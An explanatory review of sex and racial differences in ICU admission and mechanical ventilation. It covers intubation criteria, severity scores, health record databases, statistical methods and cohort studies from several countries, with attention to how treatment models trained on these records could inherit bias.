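# Sex and racial disparities in intensive care treatment, and how algorithmic systems might reproduce them

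## Intensive care, mechanical ventilation and the records they leave

An intensive care unit (ICU) is a hospital ward for patients whose organs are failing or may fail. Staff monitor patients closely and use machines and drugs to do part of the work of the lungs, kidneys or circulation (organ support). In many countries, doctors admit women to intensive care and put them on ventilators less often than men. In the United States, Asian, Black and Hispanic patients receive ventilation at lower rates than White patients with similar recorded illness. Researchers disagree about how much of these differences comes from bias and whether the differences harm anyone. The dispute now matters in practice because developers are using records of this care to build systems that recommend treatment.

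A man and a woman with pneumonia, both aged 65, might have charts showing the same blood oxygen, blood pressure and laboratory results. Doctors might still pass a tube into the man's windpipe and connect him to a ventilator, while the woman goes on breathing through a mask. There may be a good reason that neither chart records, such as her looking less tired or having told the staff that she did not want the tube. Or perhaps the staff took her breathlessness less seriously because she is a woman. Years later, a developer might train a model on these charts and thousands of others to recommend who should get a ventilator. Whether the model reproduces sound judgment or prejudice depends on why the two patients were treated differently, which charts alone seldom show.

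### Admission and breathing support

Patients usually reach the ICU from the emergency department, an operating room or an ordinary ward. The doctor in charge there requests a bed, and in most hospitals an intensivist (a specialist in intensive care) accepts or declines. Patients can also refuse admission. Doctors have little discretion when someone already needs a ventilator, so most of their choices concern patients who are ill but not yet on organ support. *Characterizing equity of intensive care unit admissions for sepsis* examined whether admissions of such patients changed as 27 hospitals around Philadelphia and in Northern California came under strain. According to Relias Media's *Do Race and Ethnicity Affect the Likelihood of ICU Admission?*, the researchers excluded patients who needed ventilation or drugs to raise blood pressure, as well as those whose illness was too mild to make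 ICU admission likely.

Breathing support comes in steps. A patient short of oxygen first gets more of it, through a mask or through soft nasal prongs that can deliver a high flow. In noninvasive ventilation, a machine pushes air under pressure through a tight mask while the patient stays awake. For invasive ventilation, a clinician sedates the patient and passes a tube into the windpipe (intubation), and the machine then drives or assists each breath. This can save the life of someone who would otherwise tire and stop breathing, but it is also dangerous. *Oxygenation thresholds for invasive ventilation in hypoxemic respiratory failure* (Yarnell, Angriman and colleagues, 2023) lists cardiac arrest around the time of intubation, lung injury from the ventilator, pneumonia, delirium and muscle weakness among the risks.

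### When to intubate

Doctors have no agreed physiological threshold for intubation. The French guideline *Oxygen therapy in acute hypoxemic respiratory failure* (2024) calls for it after a cardiac or respiratory arrest due to lack of oxygen, and when oxygen saturation, the share of the blood's hemoglobin that carries oxygen, stays below 88% despite every other form of support. It also lists signs that should make doctors consider intubation, including a breathing rate above 30, agitation, drowsiness and visible respiratory distress. The panel labeled all of this as opinion because no study has compared intubating such patients with not intubating them. Several of the signs, agitation and distress in particular, depend on how a clinician sees the patient.

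Laghi, Shaikh and Caccani (2024), in *Basing intubation of acutely hypoxemic patients on physiologic principles*, describe the decision whether to intubate as one of the hardest in intensive care when the patient has low blood oxygen but no obvious distress. Waiting prolongs the lack of oxygen, and acting early exposes the patient to the risks of the tube and the ventilator. *Oxygen therapy and noninvasive respiratory supports in acute hypoxemic respiratory failure* distinguishes delayed intubation, which comes some time after the patient met the criteria, from late intubation, which may follow a late deterioration. So if doctors intubate one group of patients later than another, that group has not necessarily waited too long.

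Yarnell and colleagues tried to find the best threshold. A randomized trial was not feasible because experts could not agree on which thresholds to test, so the team used hospital records to predict what would have happened to the same patients under different rules. Each rule used the SF ratio, which is oxygen saturation in percent divided by the fraction of oxygen in the gas the patient breathes. A healthy person breathing ordinary air has an SF ratio of about 467 (98 divided by 0.21), while a patient whose saturation is 88% on 80% oxygen has a ratio of 110. The team applied three rules to 3,357 patients in Boston and 1,279 in Amsterdam.

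| Rule | Ventilated within 28 days, Boston | Died within 28 days, Boston | Ventilated within 28 days, Amsterdam | Died within 28 days, Amsterdam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intubate when SF falls below 110 | 72% | 22.2% | 51% | 14.6% |
| Intubate when SF falls below 98 | 47% | 24.1% | 28% | 13.2% |
| Intubate when SF falls below 88 | 19% | 25.8% | 19% | 12.7% |

Earlier intubation lowered predicted deaths in Boston and raised them in Amsterdam. The Boston patients were more likely to die, and the authors suspect that sicker patients gain more from the ventilator. The hospitals also differed in their share of ICU beds, which was 11% of all beds in Boston and 4.4% in Amsterdam, and the Dutch records were older and included fewer of the factors that influence the decision to intubate. The predictions also call for some caution, because the same model predicted 25.1% mortality under doctors' actual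 practice in Boston, where 22.2% of the patients died. That error is nearly as large as the gap between the strictest and loosest rules.

Another analysis of the Boston records, *Effect of immediate initiation of invasive ventilation on mortality* (2024), linked immediate intubation to fewer deaths within a year, but the benefit did not appear in several re-analyses that used other statistical methods. We therefore cannot tell from a lower ventilation rate alone whether a group of patients was worse off, since they may have missed treatment they needed or avoided treatment they did not need.

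### Severity scores and treatment limitations

To compare patients, researchers need a measure of how ill they are. A severity score turns vital signs and blood tests into a number, and the most common one in this field is the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment, or SOFA. European specialists drew it up at a meeting in Versailles in 1994 and published it in 1996, as *Update of the sequential organ failure assessment score* recounts. It covers six organ systems:

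- lungs (blood oxygen relative to inhaled oxygen);
- clotting (platelet count);
- liver (bilirubin, a waste product in the blood);
- circulation (blood pressure and the drugs that raise it);
- brain (how well the patient responds);
- kidneys (creatinine, another waste product, or urine output).

The SOFA score assigns each organ system 0 to 4 points, and a higher total, up to 24, means worse organ function. *Validation of SOFA-2 score in sepsis and exploration of its extension* notes that SOFA's designers wanted to describe organ failure, whereas most other severity scores aim mainly to predict death. Planners have since proposed using SOFA to ration ventilators, however.

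When researchers use the SOFA score to compare groups, patients with the same total can differ in their need for a ventilator. A total of 6 can come from badly failing lungs and slightly impaired kidneys, or from mild trouble in all six organ systems. The score also depends partly on treatment. Under the original rules, a patient gets the top two lung scores only while on breathing support, and most of the circulation points depend on which drugs the doctors gave, so a patient who receives less treatment can look less ill. A 2025 revision, SOFA-2, updated the drugs, devices and cut-offs. According to *Patient-level reclassification and discordance between SOFA and SOFA-2*, it separates patients who die from those who survive slightly better than the original (0.79 against 0.77, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect).

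Some patients go without a ventilator because of a treatment limitation, a recorded decision not to use certain treatments, such as an order not to intubate. If researchers overlook these orders, they count a respected refusal as a missing treatment. Mohammed, Matos and colleagues (2023), in *Racial Disparities in Invasive ICU Treatments Among Septic Patients*, excluded everyone who had an order against resuscitation and intubation on admission. This accounts for early refusals, but not for decisions that families and doctors reach later in the stay. It also does not show whether doctors steer some groups toward such orders more readily than others.

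### The databases

Much of the research draws on MIMIC-IV, a public database from one hospital, the Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. *MIMIC-IV* (Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues, 2024) documents the current release, which covers 94,458 ICU stays by 65,366 people between 2008 and 2022. Many published studies use earlier versions that end in 2019. The database holds laboratory results, drug orders, bedside measurements and billing codes, with names removed and dates shifted. Its makers left the data uncleaned so that the records would reflect real practice.

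eICU is broader. It grew out of a telehealth system through which remote staff support ICU teams at the bedside, and it contains more than 200,000 stays at 208 US hospitals in 2014 and 2015. In Australia and New Zealand, the two countries' intensive care society runs a registry, the Adult Patient Database, to which most ICUs there report. For each admission it records the diagnosis, the most abnormal measurements of the first 24 hours and whether the patient survived. Its size and national reach are its strengths, but it lacks the hour-by-hour detail of MIMIC-IV.

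MIMIC-IV also covers people who came to the hospital's emergency department but never entered the ICU. Of its 364,627 patients, 141,175 were seen only in the emergency department, so researchers can use it to study who gets into intensive care. eICU and the registry include only patients who got a bed in a unit, so they cannot show whom doctors turned away. The records also lack any measurement that staff did not take or enter. Pradhan, Haug and colleagues (2025)ُstudied lactate, a blood test that helps doctors recognize septic shock, in *Potential source of bias in AI models*, which covered 15,601 MIMIC-IV patients with sepsis (organ failure brought on by infection). About 60% had no lactate value for the second day, and doctors repeated the test about 6% less often in women than in comparable men. Developers commonly fill such gaps with normal values, assuming that a test nobody ordered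 would have come back normal.

Hospital records rarely distinguish sex, which refers to biology, from gender, which refers to social role and identity. The difference matters because lung size is related to sex, while a doctor's response to a complaint may depend more on gender. MIMIC-IV has only one field, which most researchers report as sex, although Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues (2023) call it "administrative gender" in *MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible electronic health record dataset*.

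Recorded race is even less certain. Mohammed and colleagues state that MIMIC-IV patients either reported their own race on admission or had hospital staff assign it. The field merges race with ethnicity, and *Assessing the effect of race on machine learning models predicting hospital admissions* (2026) found no detailed account of how the hospital collected it. *Patterns in Duration of Emergency Department Boarding and Variation by Sociodemographic Factors* (2025) explains that staff at another hospital are supposed to ask patients their race, but do not always do so when a patient is unresponsive. Unresponsive patients are also among the most likely to need a ventilator, so errors in recorded race may be more common among ventilated patients. In the Boston group that Yarnell and colleagues studied, 12% of patients had "other" or unknown race, more than the 10% recorded as Black.

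### How to read the statistics

Suppose a hospital ventilates 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. The odds of ventilation are 50 to 50, or 1, for the men and 40 to 60, or 0.67, for the women. Dividing the women's odds by the men's gives an odds ratio of 0.67, where 1 would mean no difference. The women's chance of ventilation is 40% instead of 50%, which is a fifth lower, not a third lower, as the odds ratio could be misread to mean. When a treatment is common, as ventilation is in the ICU, an odds ratio makes the gap look larger than a simple comparison of chances would.

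A hazard ratio here compares the rates at which women and men are intubated over time. If 80 of the men and 80 of the women are still breathing without a tube at some point on the first day, and doctors intubate four of the men and three of the women in the next hour, the hourly rates are 5% and 3.75%, and the hazard ratio for women is 0.75. Over a whole study, a ratio below 1 can mean that fewer women are intubated, that they are intubated later, or both. Either kind of ratio normally comes with a 95% interval, roughly the range of values that fit the data. If that range includes 1, the data are compatible with no difference.

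Adjustment means comparing patients who are alike on recorded factors. Suppose 60 of the 100 men but only 44 of the 100 women were severely ill. Doctors ventilated 45 of the 60 severely ill men and 33 of the 44 severely ill women, which is 75% in each case. They ventilated 5 of the 40 men and 7 of the 56 women with milder illness, which is 12.5% in each case. After adjustment for severity, the odds ratio is 1, meaning there is no gap between men and women. Real studies adjust for many factors at once. Mohammed and colleagues extracted 50 variables per patient, including insurance, English proficiency, vital signs and SOFA score.

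Statistical adjustment cannot account for factors that were never recorded. Yarnell and colleagues acknowledge that the decision to intubate draws on the diagnosis, the outlook and a detailed assessment of the patient's breathing, none of which their data captured. Adjustment is also unreliable if an instrument misreads one group more than another. And if unequal care has already affected a factor, as it can with the drug points in SOFA, adjusting for that factor may hide part of the gap the researcher set out to measure.

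### Difference and disparity

A difference is any gap in treatment between groups, and a disparity is the part of that gap that medical need and patients' informed wishes do not explain. The distinction goes back to *Unequal Treatment*, a 2002 report by the US Institute of Medicine, which also excluded gaps due to access to care from disparities, according to *Incorporating translational research with clinical research to increase effectiveness in healthcare*. Some writers use the word more loosely. *Disparities in the Clinical Encounter* applies it to whatever gap remains after statistical adjustment, so the size of a disparity depends on what the researchers measured.

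The word "informed" matters in this definition. US doctors implant defibrillators, devices that shock a failing heart back into rhythm, less often in Black patients than in White patients with comparable medical grounds. *Population Health Could Do Far More to Mitigate Health Disparities* considers two explanations, which would produce the same treatment records. If Black patients receive the same counseling and more of them decline surgery, the gap may reflect a preference that doctors should respect. If they receive less counseling, the gap is a disparity.

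### Policies

Researchers who build treatment models use the word policy for any rule, human or learned, that maps what clinicians know about a patient to a treatment. "Intubate when the SF ratio falls below 98" is a policy with a single input. Doctors' habits are also a policy, but an unwritten one that gives probabilities. Of ten patients with the same chart, doctors might intubate three. To model usual care, Yarnell and colleagues estimated such a policy, using each patient's changing measurements to compute how likely the doctors were to intubate. A developer can train a model to reproduce doctors' habits or to look for a policy with fewer deaths, and these two aims may produce quite different recommendations from the same charts.

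## Cohort studies of sex differences in admission and ventilation

Women make up 35% to 45% of ICU patients in high-income countries, as Modra (2025) notes in *Sex differences in the ICU patient population in Australia and New Zealand*, a doctoral thesis. Researchers have used hospital records and national registries to look for the reason and to examine whether doctors treat women differently after they are admitted to intensive care. These cohort studies follow patients through their records without assigning anyone a treatment. They can measure a gap quite precisely but are much less able to explain it.

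### Admission

Thirteen hospitals in Ontario, Canada, admitted 466,792 patients in 2001 and 2002. Women were 57.0% of all admissions but only 39.9% of the patients in intensive care. Childbirth explains part of this difference, because women were 50.1% of the patients admitted for other reasons. The gap widened with age. Among patients aged 50 or over, women had lower odds than men of entering the ICU (odds ratio 0.68, 95% interval 0.66 to 0.71), after adjustment for diagnosis and chronic illness. Ability to pay is an unlikely explanation, because Canada's health system is meant to give everyone equal access.

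The researchers could not adjust for how ill patients were at the time, because they had severity scores only for people who reached the ICU. A man and a woman with pneumonia therefore counted as alike even if only one of them was struggling to breathe. If doctors made women wait for a bed until they were sicker than men, women should arrive with higher severity scores. In Ontario the scores were similar. *Management and outcomes in women and men weaning from invasive mechanical ventilation* (2026) cites an Austrian study in which women arrived sicker, while Modra found that women in Australia and New Zealand arrived slightly younger and less ill than men. Comparing patients on arrival is only a rough, indirect check, because the averages also depend on which illnesses bring men and women to the unit.

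Shen, Lu and Yang (2011), in *Women receive more trials of noninvasive ventilation for acute respiratory failure*, found a similar gap in Taiwan, using insurance claims from a random sample of one million people in the country's compulsory health scheme. Of the 128,327 people in the sample who were hospitalized between 2005 and 2007, 10.6% of the men and 7.5% of the women went to intensive care, and 6.0% of the men and 4.1% of the women received some kind of ventilation. After adjustment, women's odds ratios were 0.77 for intensive care and 0.84 for ventilation. The ventilation odds ratio was adjusted for ICU admission, so it excludes any part of the gap that arose from differences in admission. The claims contained no vital signs, so the researchers had to judge severity from billing codes for organ failure.

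A few kinds of illness account for much of the imbalance. In Australia and New Zealand, more than half of it comes from admissions after heart and blood-vessel surgery, according to Modra. Men have more of the disease that leads to these operations, so many of the women who seem to be missing from the ICU may not have needed intensive care. But doctors also decide whom to investigate for heart disease. Modra cites two 1991 papers showing that women with coronary disease were less likely than men to get angiography, the X-ray of the heart's arteries that usually precedes surgery. ICU registries start too late in a patient's history to record such decisions.

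### Ventilation inside the ICU

In *Sex Differences in Treatment of Adult Intensive Care Patients*, Modra, Higgins and colleagues (2022) pooled 21 studies of 545,538 patients admitted to intensive care. Women had lower odds than men of receiving invasive ventilation (odds ratio 0.83, 95% interval 0.77 to 0.89) and dialysis (odds ratio 0.79). They also left the ICU about six hours sooner on average. Women who were ventilated stayed on the ventilator about as long as men did.

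The I² statistic for the ventilation result was 90.4%, meaning that an estimated 90% of the variation among study results is beyond what chance differences in the patients included would produce. That variation reflects real differences among the studies in their patients, hospitals or methods. The figure of 0.83 is therefore an average of gaps of different sizes. Its interval reflects how precisely the studies estimate that average, and the gap at a particular hospital could lie well outside it.

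About three-quarters of the studies had a high risk of bias in at least one respect, most often because their patients were unrepresentative or the men and women were not properly comparable. The gap remained when Modra and colleagues excluded these studies, and also when they pooled only adjusted results.

Nearly half of the pooled patients came from one US database, which Mahmood, Eldeirawi and Wahidi (2012) analyzed in *Association of gender with outcomes in critically ill patients*. The gap there was small, with 40.1% of men and 37.9% of women receiving ventilation (an odds ratio of about 0.91 for women relative to men). That comparison is unadjusted, and the women were on average older and had higher severity scores, which would normally lead to more ventilation. But the men were more likely to have come from surgery and twice as likely to have had a coronary bypass. Patients usually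 leave that operation with the breathing tube still in place, so ICU staff don't have to decide whether to intubate them.

The largest gap comes from the Adult Patient Database, the registry for Australia and New Zealand. *Sex Differences in Vital Organ Support Provided to ICU Patients* (Modra, Higgins and colleagues, 2024) examined 699,535 admissions to 199 units between 2018 and 2021. It adjusted for severity, diagnosis, hospital, year and any treatment limitation already in force on admission. The odds ratio for invasive ventilation in women compared with men was 0.64 (99% interval 0.63 to 0.65). If doctors ventilated half of the men, they would ventilate about 39% of comparable women. The narrow interval makes chance an unlikely explanation, but unrecorded factors could still contribute to the gap.

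Women may be more likely than men to get the gentler form of ventilation, through a mask rather than a tube. In Taiwan, Shen and colleagues found that 8.6% of ventilated women and 5.7% of ventilated men had only a mask, an adjusted odds ratio of 1.61. The difference was largest in patients with heart failure (2.76) and absent in those with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a lasting narrowing of the airways. Evidence for mask ventilation is strongest in that disease, and clearer rules may leave less room for a patient's sex to affect the choice. Shen and colleagues lean toward bias as the explanation, but they note that women tend to report more breathlessness than men with similar breathing, which could prompt doctors to offer a mask sooner. Some patients who had only a mask may also have refused a tube.

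Substitution cannot be the full explanation, though. In the Australian and New Zealand registry, women were also less likely to receive noninvasive ventilation, dialysis and drugs that support blood pressure. The only exception was ECMO, a rarely used machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body.

### The Swedish registry

*Age-related sex differences in intensive care treatment and outcomes* (Hägglöf, Eriksson and colleagues, 2025) studied the first admissions of 303,875 adults between January 2012 and August 2024, using a Swedish registry that covers all 81 of the country's ICUs. Women were 42.8% of the patients. Doctors put 36.1% of the men and 31.4% of the women on invasive ventilation. The researchers adjusted for age and for SAPS 3, a score that uses chronic illness, the reason for admission and measurements taken on arrival to estimate the risk of death. After adjustment,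 the odds ratio for women compared with men was 0.86 for ventilation (0.84 to 0.87) and 0.82 for continuous dialysis.

Before adjustment, 19.5% of women and 20.6% of men died within 30 days. But the men were a little sicker on arrival, and after adjustment women's odds ratio for death was 1.03 (1.01 to 1.05). At the death rates in this registry, that is about one extra death for every 200 women. An earlier study of the same registry, *Gender differences in outcome and use of resources do exist*, covered 127,254 admissions between 2008 and 2012 and found no overall difference in adjusted mortality.

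Young women were less likely to die than young men with the same score, but this advantage did not hold at all ages. The odds ratio for death was lowest at age 23 (0.81), rose to a maximum of 1.07 at age 66, and declined again in the oldest patients. Patients aged 51 or over accounted for 94% of deaths, so they dominate the overall result. By contrast, women received less ventilation than men at nearly all ages, and the gap was somewhat wider below 51 (odds ratio 0.81) than above it (0.89). If a lack of ventilation were causing deaths among women, one would expect higher mortality among younger women than among younger men, but their adjusted mortality was, if anything, lower.

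The results also varied by diagnosis. Acute respiratory distress syndrome, or ARDS, is a severe inflammation of the lungs.

| Diagnosis | Share of women | Women's odds ratio for invasive ventilation | Women's odds ratio for death within 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acute brain injury | 38.8% | 1.09 (1.02–1.17) | 0.91 (0.84–0.98) |
| Sepsis | 42.4% | 0.97 (0.93–1.01) | 1.16 (1.11–1.22) |
| Bacterial pneumonia | 40.6% | 0.92 (0.83–1.01) | 0.82 (0.74–0.92) |
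| Trauma | 25.2% | 0.86 (0.76–0.96) | 1.11 (0.91–1.36) |
| ARDS | 35.9% | 0.84 (0.72–0.98) | 0.77 (0.65–0.90) |
| Cardiac arrest | 33.7% | 0.84 (0.76–0.92) | 1.42 (1.32–1.53) |

Receiving less ventilation was not consistently associated with higher mortality among women. Women with ARDS and women after cardiac arrest had the same odds ratio for ventilation relative to men, but women with ARDS died less often than men, while those who had a cardiac arrest died much more often. Women with sepsis received about as much ventilation as men but had higher mortality.

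### Where the gap is small or absent

A few studies found no difference. *Sex differences in the use of mechanical ventilation* (Stretti, Utebay and colleagues, 2024) compared 532 men and 431 women in the neurocritical care unit of the University Hospital Zurich. Doctors ventilated 63.1% of the men and 63.3% of the women. Patients with brain disease often need a tube because they cannot keep their airway open, even when their lungs are sound. Stretti and colleagues suggest that the gap seen elsewhere depends on the diagnosis, and the Swedish result for brain injury fits this. But with only 963 patients, by a rough calculation, chance could have hidden a true gap of about six percentage points, which is more than the 4.7-point gap in the whole Swedish registry.

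*A cohort study investigating the occurrence of differences in care provided* (Zettersten, Jäderling and colleagues, 2021) examined 9,017 patients treated at Stockholm's Karolinska hospital between 2006 and 2016. Overall, men were more likely than women to receive ventilation, with an odds ratio of 1.28. This is equivalent to 0.78 for women, a slightly wider gap than the national one. The study adjusted for age, chronic illness and predicted risk of death, but not for diagnosis. Some of the gap may therefore come from injuries, which accounted for 30% of men's admissions and 16% of women's. Among patients with respiratory disease, men still received more ventilation, with an odds ratio of 1.22 (1.01 to 1.49). Men and women with sepsis received ventilation equally often. The data on cardiac arrest were too sparse to show whether there was a gap, with an interval for women that ran from half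 the men's odds to almost double.

*Does Gender Impact Intensity of Care* compared older men and women in a medical (non-surgical) ICU and found that they received equally intensive care and survived equally often. It measured intensity by scoring the total work that staff did for each patient, so it could have missed a difference in one treatment.

Neither the Stockholm nor the national data show a ventilation gap between men and women with sepsis, who are among the sickest patients in the unit. But in the national registry, women with sepsis received less dialysis than men, and *Age- and Sex-Related Outcomes in Patients with Sepsis or Septic Shock* (2026) reports that doctors at a single center gave dialysis to 47.6% of men and 36.2% of women with similar severity scores.

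### Treatment limitations

Women might receive less ventilation because more of them have decided against it. In *Timing matters*, a national Swiss study, Amacher, Gebert and colleagues (2026) examined 654,660 ICU stays between 2016 and 2024. Staff recorded a treatment limitation at admission for 12.0% of women and 8.6% of men (adjusted odds ratio for women 1.26). This difference was widest for trauma (1.45) and for heart and circulatory disease (1.40). Among patients admitted without a limitation, the gap in later limitations was much smaller (1.10).

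Amacher and colleagues point out that doctors make the early decisions quickly and with little information, so assumptions about a patient's sex can influence them more. But some early limitations are directives that patients brought with them, and the patient's own wishes were the recorded reason more often for women than for men. The gap may also be smaller later in the stay partly because the analysis of later decisions left out everyone who already had a limitation, and therefore many of the women who felt most strongly about limiting treatment.

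*Sex differences in limitations of life-sustaining treatment in the intensive care unit* (Hägglöf, Eriksson and colleagues, 2026), a Swedish study of 111,354 patients, found that 25.3% of women and 23.8% of men had treatment limitations, with an adjusted odds ratio of 1.21. Doctors also set these limitations earlier for women, at a median of 2.8 hours after admission compared with 4.5 hours for men. Among patients with a new limitation set in the ICU, doctors ruled out invasive ventilation for 47.3% of women and 42.6% of men. There was no clear difference for dialysis, resuscitation or blood pressure drugs.

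These orders can explain only part of the gap in ventilation. If the same percentages held for all limitations in the study, orders against a breathing tube would cover about 12% of women and 10% of men. That two-point difference is less than half of the 4.7-point gap in ventilation, and doctors would not have intubated all of these patients anyway. The ventilation gap is also at least as wide among young patients, few of whom have treatment limitations. In Australia and New Zealand, the large gap remained after adjustment for limitations in force on admission.

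Most of the orders rested on a doctor's view of the illness and the patient's prospects, and not all were informed refusals. In the Swedish records, staff cited the patient's autonomy in 7.8% of women's cases and 5.9% of men's, and recorded consulting the patient in 13.3% of women's cases and 11.8% of men's. Many patients were probably too ill to take part, and staff may not have recorded every conversation. Neither registry measured frailty, which is more common in women and is a legitimate reason for caution. Older women are also more often widowed, and Hägglöf and colleagues cite evidence that widowed patients are more likely to have limitations.

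### Whether the scores measure women's need correctly

Adjusted results like these depend on a severity score meaning the same thing in women and men. Modra describes a case where it did not. Doctors in many places ranked patients for liver transplants by a score that includes creatinine, a waste product of muscle. Women have less muscle on average, so at the same creatinine level a woman's kidneys are working less well than a man's. The score therefore underestimated how ill women were and placed them lower on the waiting list. SOFA and SAPS 3 also use creatinine.

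If SAPS 3 also underestimates how sick women are, that would explain why Swedish women died slightly more often than men with the same score. But it would also mean that doctors ventilated women less even though they were sicker than those men, so the true treatment gap would be wider than it appears. As Hägglöf and colleagues argue, this kind of error cannot explain why women receive less treatment. If SAPS 3 instead overestimated how sick women are, that could explain their lower ventilation rate, but their higher mortality would be harder to explain.

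In the Australian and New Zealand figures, by contrast, women had both less ventilation and lower adjusted mortality (odds ratio 0.94). A score that exaggerated women's illness would explain both. The creatinine problem makes the score understate women's illness, so the exaggeration would have to come from another part of the score or from something it leaves out.

The score might miss differences in which organs are failing because, as with SOFA, patients with different failing organs can have equal totals. It also describes patients on arrival, so it would miss any later deterioration, which Zettersten and colleagues suggest is greater in men. They cite animal experiments in which estrogen limits lung injury and inflammation, but clinical studies have not confirmed that the hormone protects critically ill women. The Swedish age pattern gives the estrogen explanation some support, since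 the ventilation gap is wider before the usual age of menopause, but most of the gap persists afterward, when estrogen levels are low.

Bias among doctors is also compatible with the data. None of the registries records why a doctor decided against intubation. Surveys that asked intensive care doctors about written cases have not found a bias against admitting women, but a considered judgment about admission may differ from a hurried bedside decision about intubation.

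### Whether less treatment harms women

The Australian and New Zealand registry offers the most direct evidence on harm. Modra and colleagues compared deaths between women and men, separately for patients who received organ support and those who did not. Among patients without organ support, women had an odds ratio for death in hospital of 0.82 compared with men (99% interval 0.76 to 0.88). Among those with organ support, it was 1.01 (0.97 to 1.04). If doctors had been refusing support to women who badly needed it, we would expect more deaths among the women who went without. Modra and colleagues conclude that the more conservative approach may not have harmed women.

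This is reassuring but not proof, because men's outcomes are an imperfect guide to how the same women would have fared with more treatment. In a hypothetical example, 1,000 men go without organ support, all with mild illness, and 40 die. Of 1,000 women who also go without it, 950 have mild illness and 19 of them die, perhaps because women tolerate such illness better. The other 50 are seriously ill and 15 die, five of whom a ventilator would have saved. Women therefore have the lower death rate, with 34 deaths to the men's 40, even though five women died for lack of treatment. The average death rate is little help in judging how patients near the borderline fared, and the doctor's decision matters for those patients.

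Equal mortality among treated patients has a similar weakness. Women on ventilators may receive worse care than men. For example, *Recorded body height and sex differences in lung-protective ventilation* (2026) found that women with ARDS received larger breaths for their body size than men with ARDS.

Evidence on survival is mixed. Shen and colleagues found similar hospital mortality for ventilated men and women in Taiwan. Mahmood and colleagues found no overall difference in the United States after adjustment (odds ratio 0.98), though mortality was lower for women under 50. But in Ontario, women aged 50 or over died in the ICU at a higher rate than comparable men (hazard ratio 1.20). The ratio fell to 1.08 by the end of the hospital stay and 1.06 after a year, when the data were also compatible with no difference. Women in the Ontario study had received less ventilation, but the researchers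 could not tell whether this caused their higher death rate.

The most worrying recent figures are for heart attacks with shock, in which the heart can no longer pump enough blood. *Sex differences in temporary mechanical circulatory support, vascular complications, and mortality* (2026), a national analysis of admissions from 2016 to 2023, reports that women were less likely than men to receive a device that helps the heart pump (odds ratio 0.77) and more likely to die (1.17). Unadjusted mortality was 35.0% for women and 29.9% for men. Less frequent use of devices explains at most part of women's higher mortality, since women also died more often among patients who received the same kind of device. Still, the finding suggests that the reassuring ventilator results may not apply to other organ support.

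It is also possible that the men are receiving too much intensive care. In Sweden, among patients with treatment limitations, men had higher severity scores than women and were more likely to die within 30 days (65.8% against 62.3%). Among all patients who died within that time, 69.8% of the men and 74.0% of the women had had a limitation. Hägglöf and colleagues worry that some men continue to receive intensive treatment after it is no longer justified. *Postoperative adverse events after spinal surgery* (2026) raises a similar concern about planned operations, after which women spent less time in intensive care than men and recovered at least as well. The paper cautions that this does not make intensive care unimportant for women.

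However, equal survival despite more treatment could mean either that the extra ventilation did not help men, or that men were sicker than their severity scores indicated and needed it to do as well as women. Ventilation that did not help would matter even if no man died of it, because it can leave survivors with weak muscles and injured lungs, which death registries do not record.

### Diagnoses in which women are few

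Modra proposes that the balance of men and women within a diagnosis affects how each sex fares. Her thesis includes a study of 1,450,782 admissions in Australia and New Zealand between 2011 and 2020. Overall, men and women had nearly the same adjusted mortality (odds ratio 0.99). Modra and her co-authors then compared the odds ratio for each of 111 diagnoses with the percentage of patients who were women. Women did worse relative to men in diagnoses where they made up a smaller share of patients. When their share was ten percentage points higher, their odds ratio for death relative to men was about 0.15 lower (for example, 1.05 instead of 1.20). The share of women accounted for 38% of the variation in odds ratios among diagnoses.

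After heart surgery, where a quarter of the patients were women, 2.2% of women and 1.2% of men died, and women's adjusted odds ratio for death was 1.63. For metabolic, kidney and blood disorders, where almost half of the patients were women, it was 0.87. Trauma did not fit this pattern, because women were only 28% of the patients but their odds ratio was 0.91.

One explanation is that doctors are slower to recognize an illness in a patient who does not fit their picture of it. Consistent with this, in diagnoses with few women, the women were sicker on arrival in the ICU relative to the men and had spent relatively longer in hospital beforehand, although the link with waiting time was weak. The pattern remained when the researchers excluded patients with treatment limitations, so earlier decisions to forgo treatment do not explain it. Another possible explanation is that doctors require women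 to be sicker before admitting them, which would mean fewer women in the unit and a greater risk among those admitted. Biology could also produce the pattern, if a disease that seldom affects one sex tends to be severe when it does.

Heart surgery must strongly affect the result, because it supplied 12% of all the patients, few of them women, and there was a large excess of deaths among those women. Modra's team also sorted hospitals by their share of women and found the same relation, which she takes as a sign that the health system contributes to it and not just the diseases. The team adjusted this comparison for diagnosis, but an ordinary adjustment would not remove an extra risk that heart surgery carries only for women. Hospitals with few women may do a lot of heart surgery, so that risk could also explain the hospital result.

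The Swedish data only partly support the hypothesis. Relatively few cardiac arrest patients were women, and they died more often than men, as the hypothesis predicts. Women also made up a smaller share of patients with ARDS, bacterial pneumonia and brain injury than of the registry overall, but they died less often than men. Hägglöf and colleagues see some support in the age pattern, because women's share was lower at the ages where their relative mortality was higher. Modra's team tested age directly in Australia and New Zealand and found no clear relation.

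## Cohort studies of racial and ethnic differences in ventilation, sedation and end-of-life care

Most cohort studies of race in intensive care come from the United States, and their results differ. Researchers who study patients already in an ICU tend to find that Asian, Black and Hispanic patients receive less ventilation than White patients. Those who study everyone in a hospital, or the records of people who died, often find that these groups receive more.

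### Patients already in intensive care

Abdelmalek, Angriman and colleagues (2024), in *Association between Patient Race and Ethnicity and Use of Invasive Ventilation*, followed 38,258 adults who were receiving oxygen without a breathing tube within a day of entering the ICU. About half came from MIMIC-IV and half from eICU, and 81% were White. The cohort excludes patients who arrived from surgery already intubated, so the study concentrates on those for whom ICU staff could still decide whether to intubate. Doctors later intubated 9.2% of the cohort, and 7.5% died.

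The researchers used a multistate model, which treats a hospital stay as a series of moves between states, such as breathing without a tube, ventilation, discharge and death. It estimates how quickly patients with given measurements make each move. A patient who goes home on the second day can no longer be intubated there, so in a simple count of intubations, a group that recovers quickly could look like one whose doctors are reluctant to intubate. The model also used measurements taken during the stay, so it compared patients whose condition was similar at the time, not just on arrival.

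The hazard ratio for invasive ventilation, relative to White patients, was 0.82 for Asian patients (95% interval 0.70 to 0.95), 0.78 for Black patients (0.71 to 0.86) and 0.70 for Hispanic patients (0.61 to 0.79). If doctors intubated 10% of White patients, these ratios would mean they intubated roughly 8% of comparable Asian and Black patients and 7% of comparable Hispanic patients. Chance is unlikely to explain any of the three gaps. But adjustment can't correct for finger sensors that overstate oxygen levels in patients with dark skin, and a falsely high reading might lead a doctor to delay ventilation.

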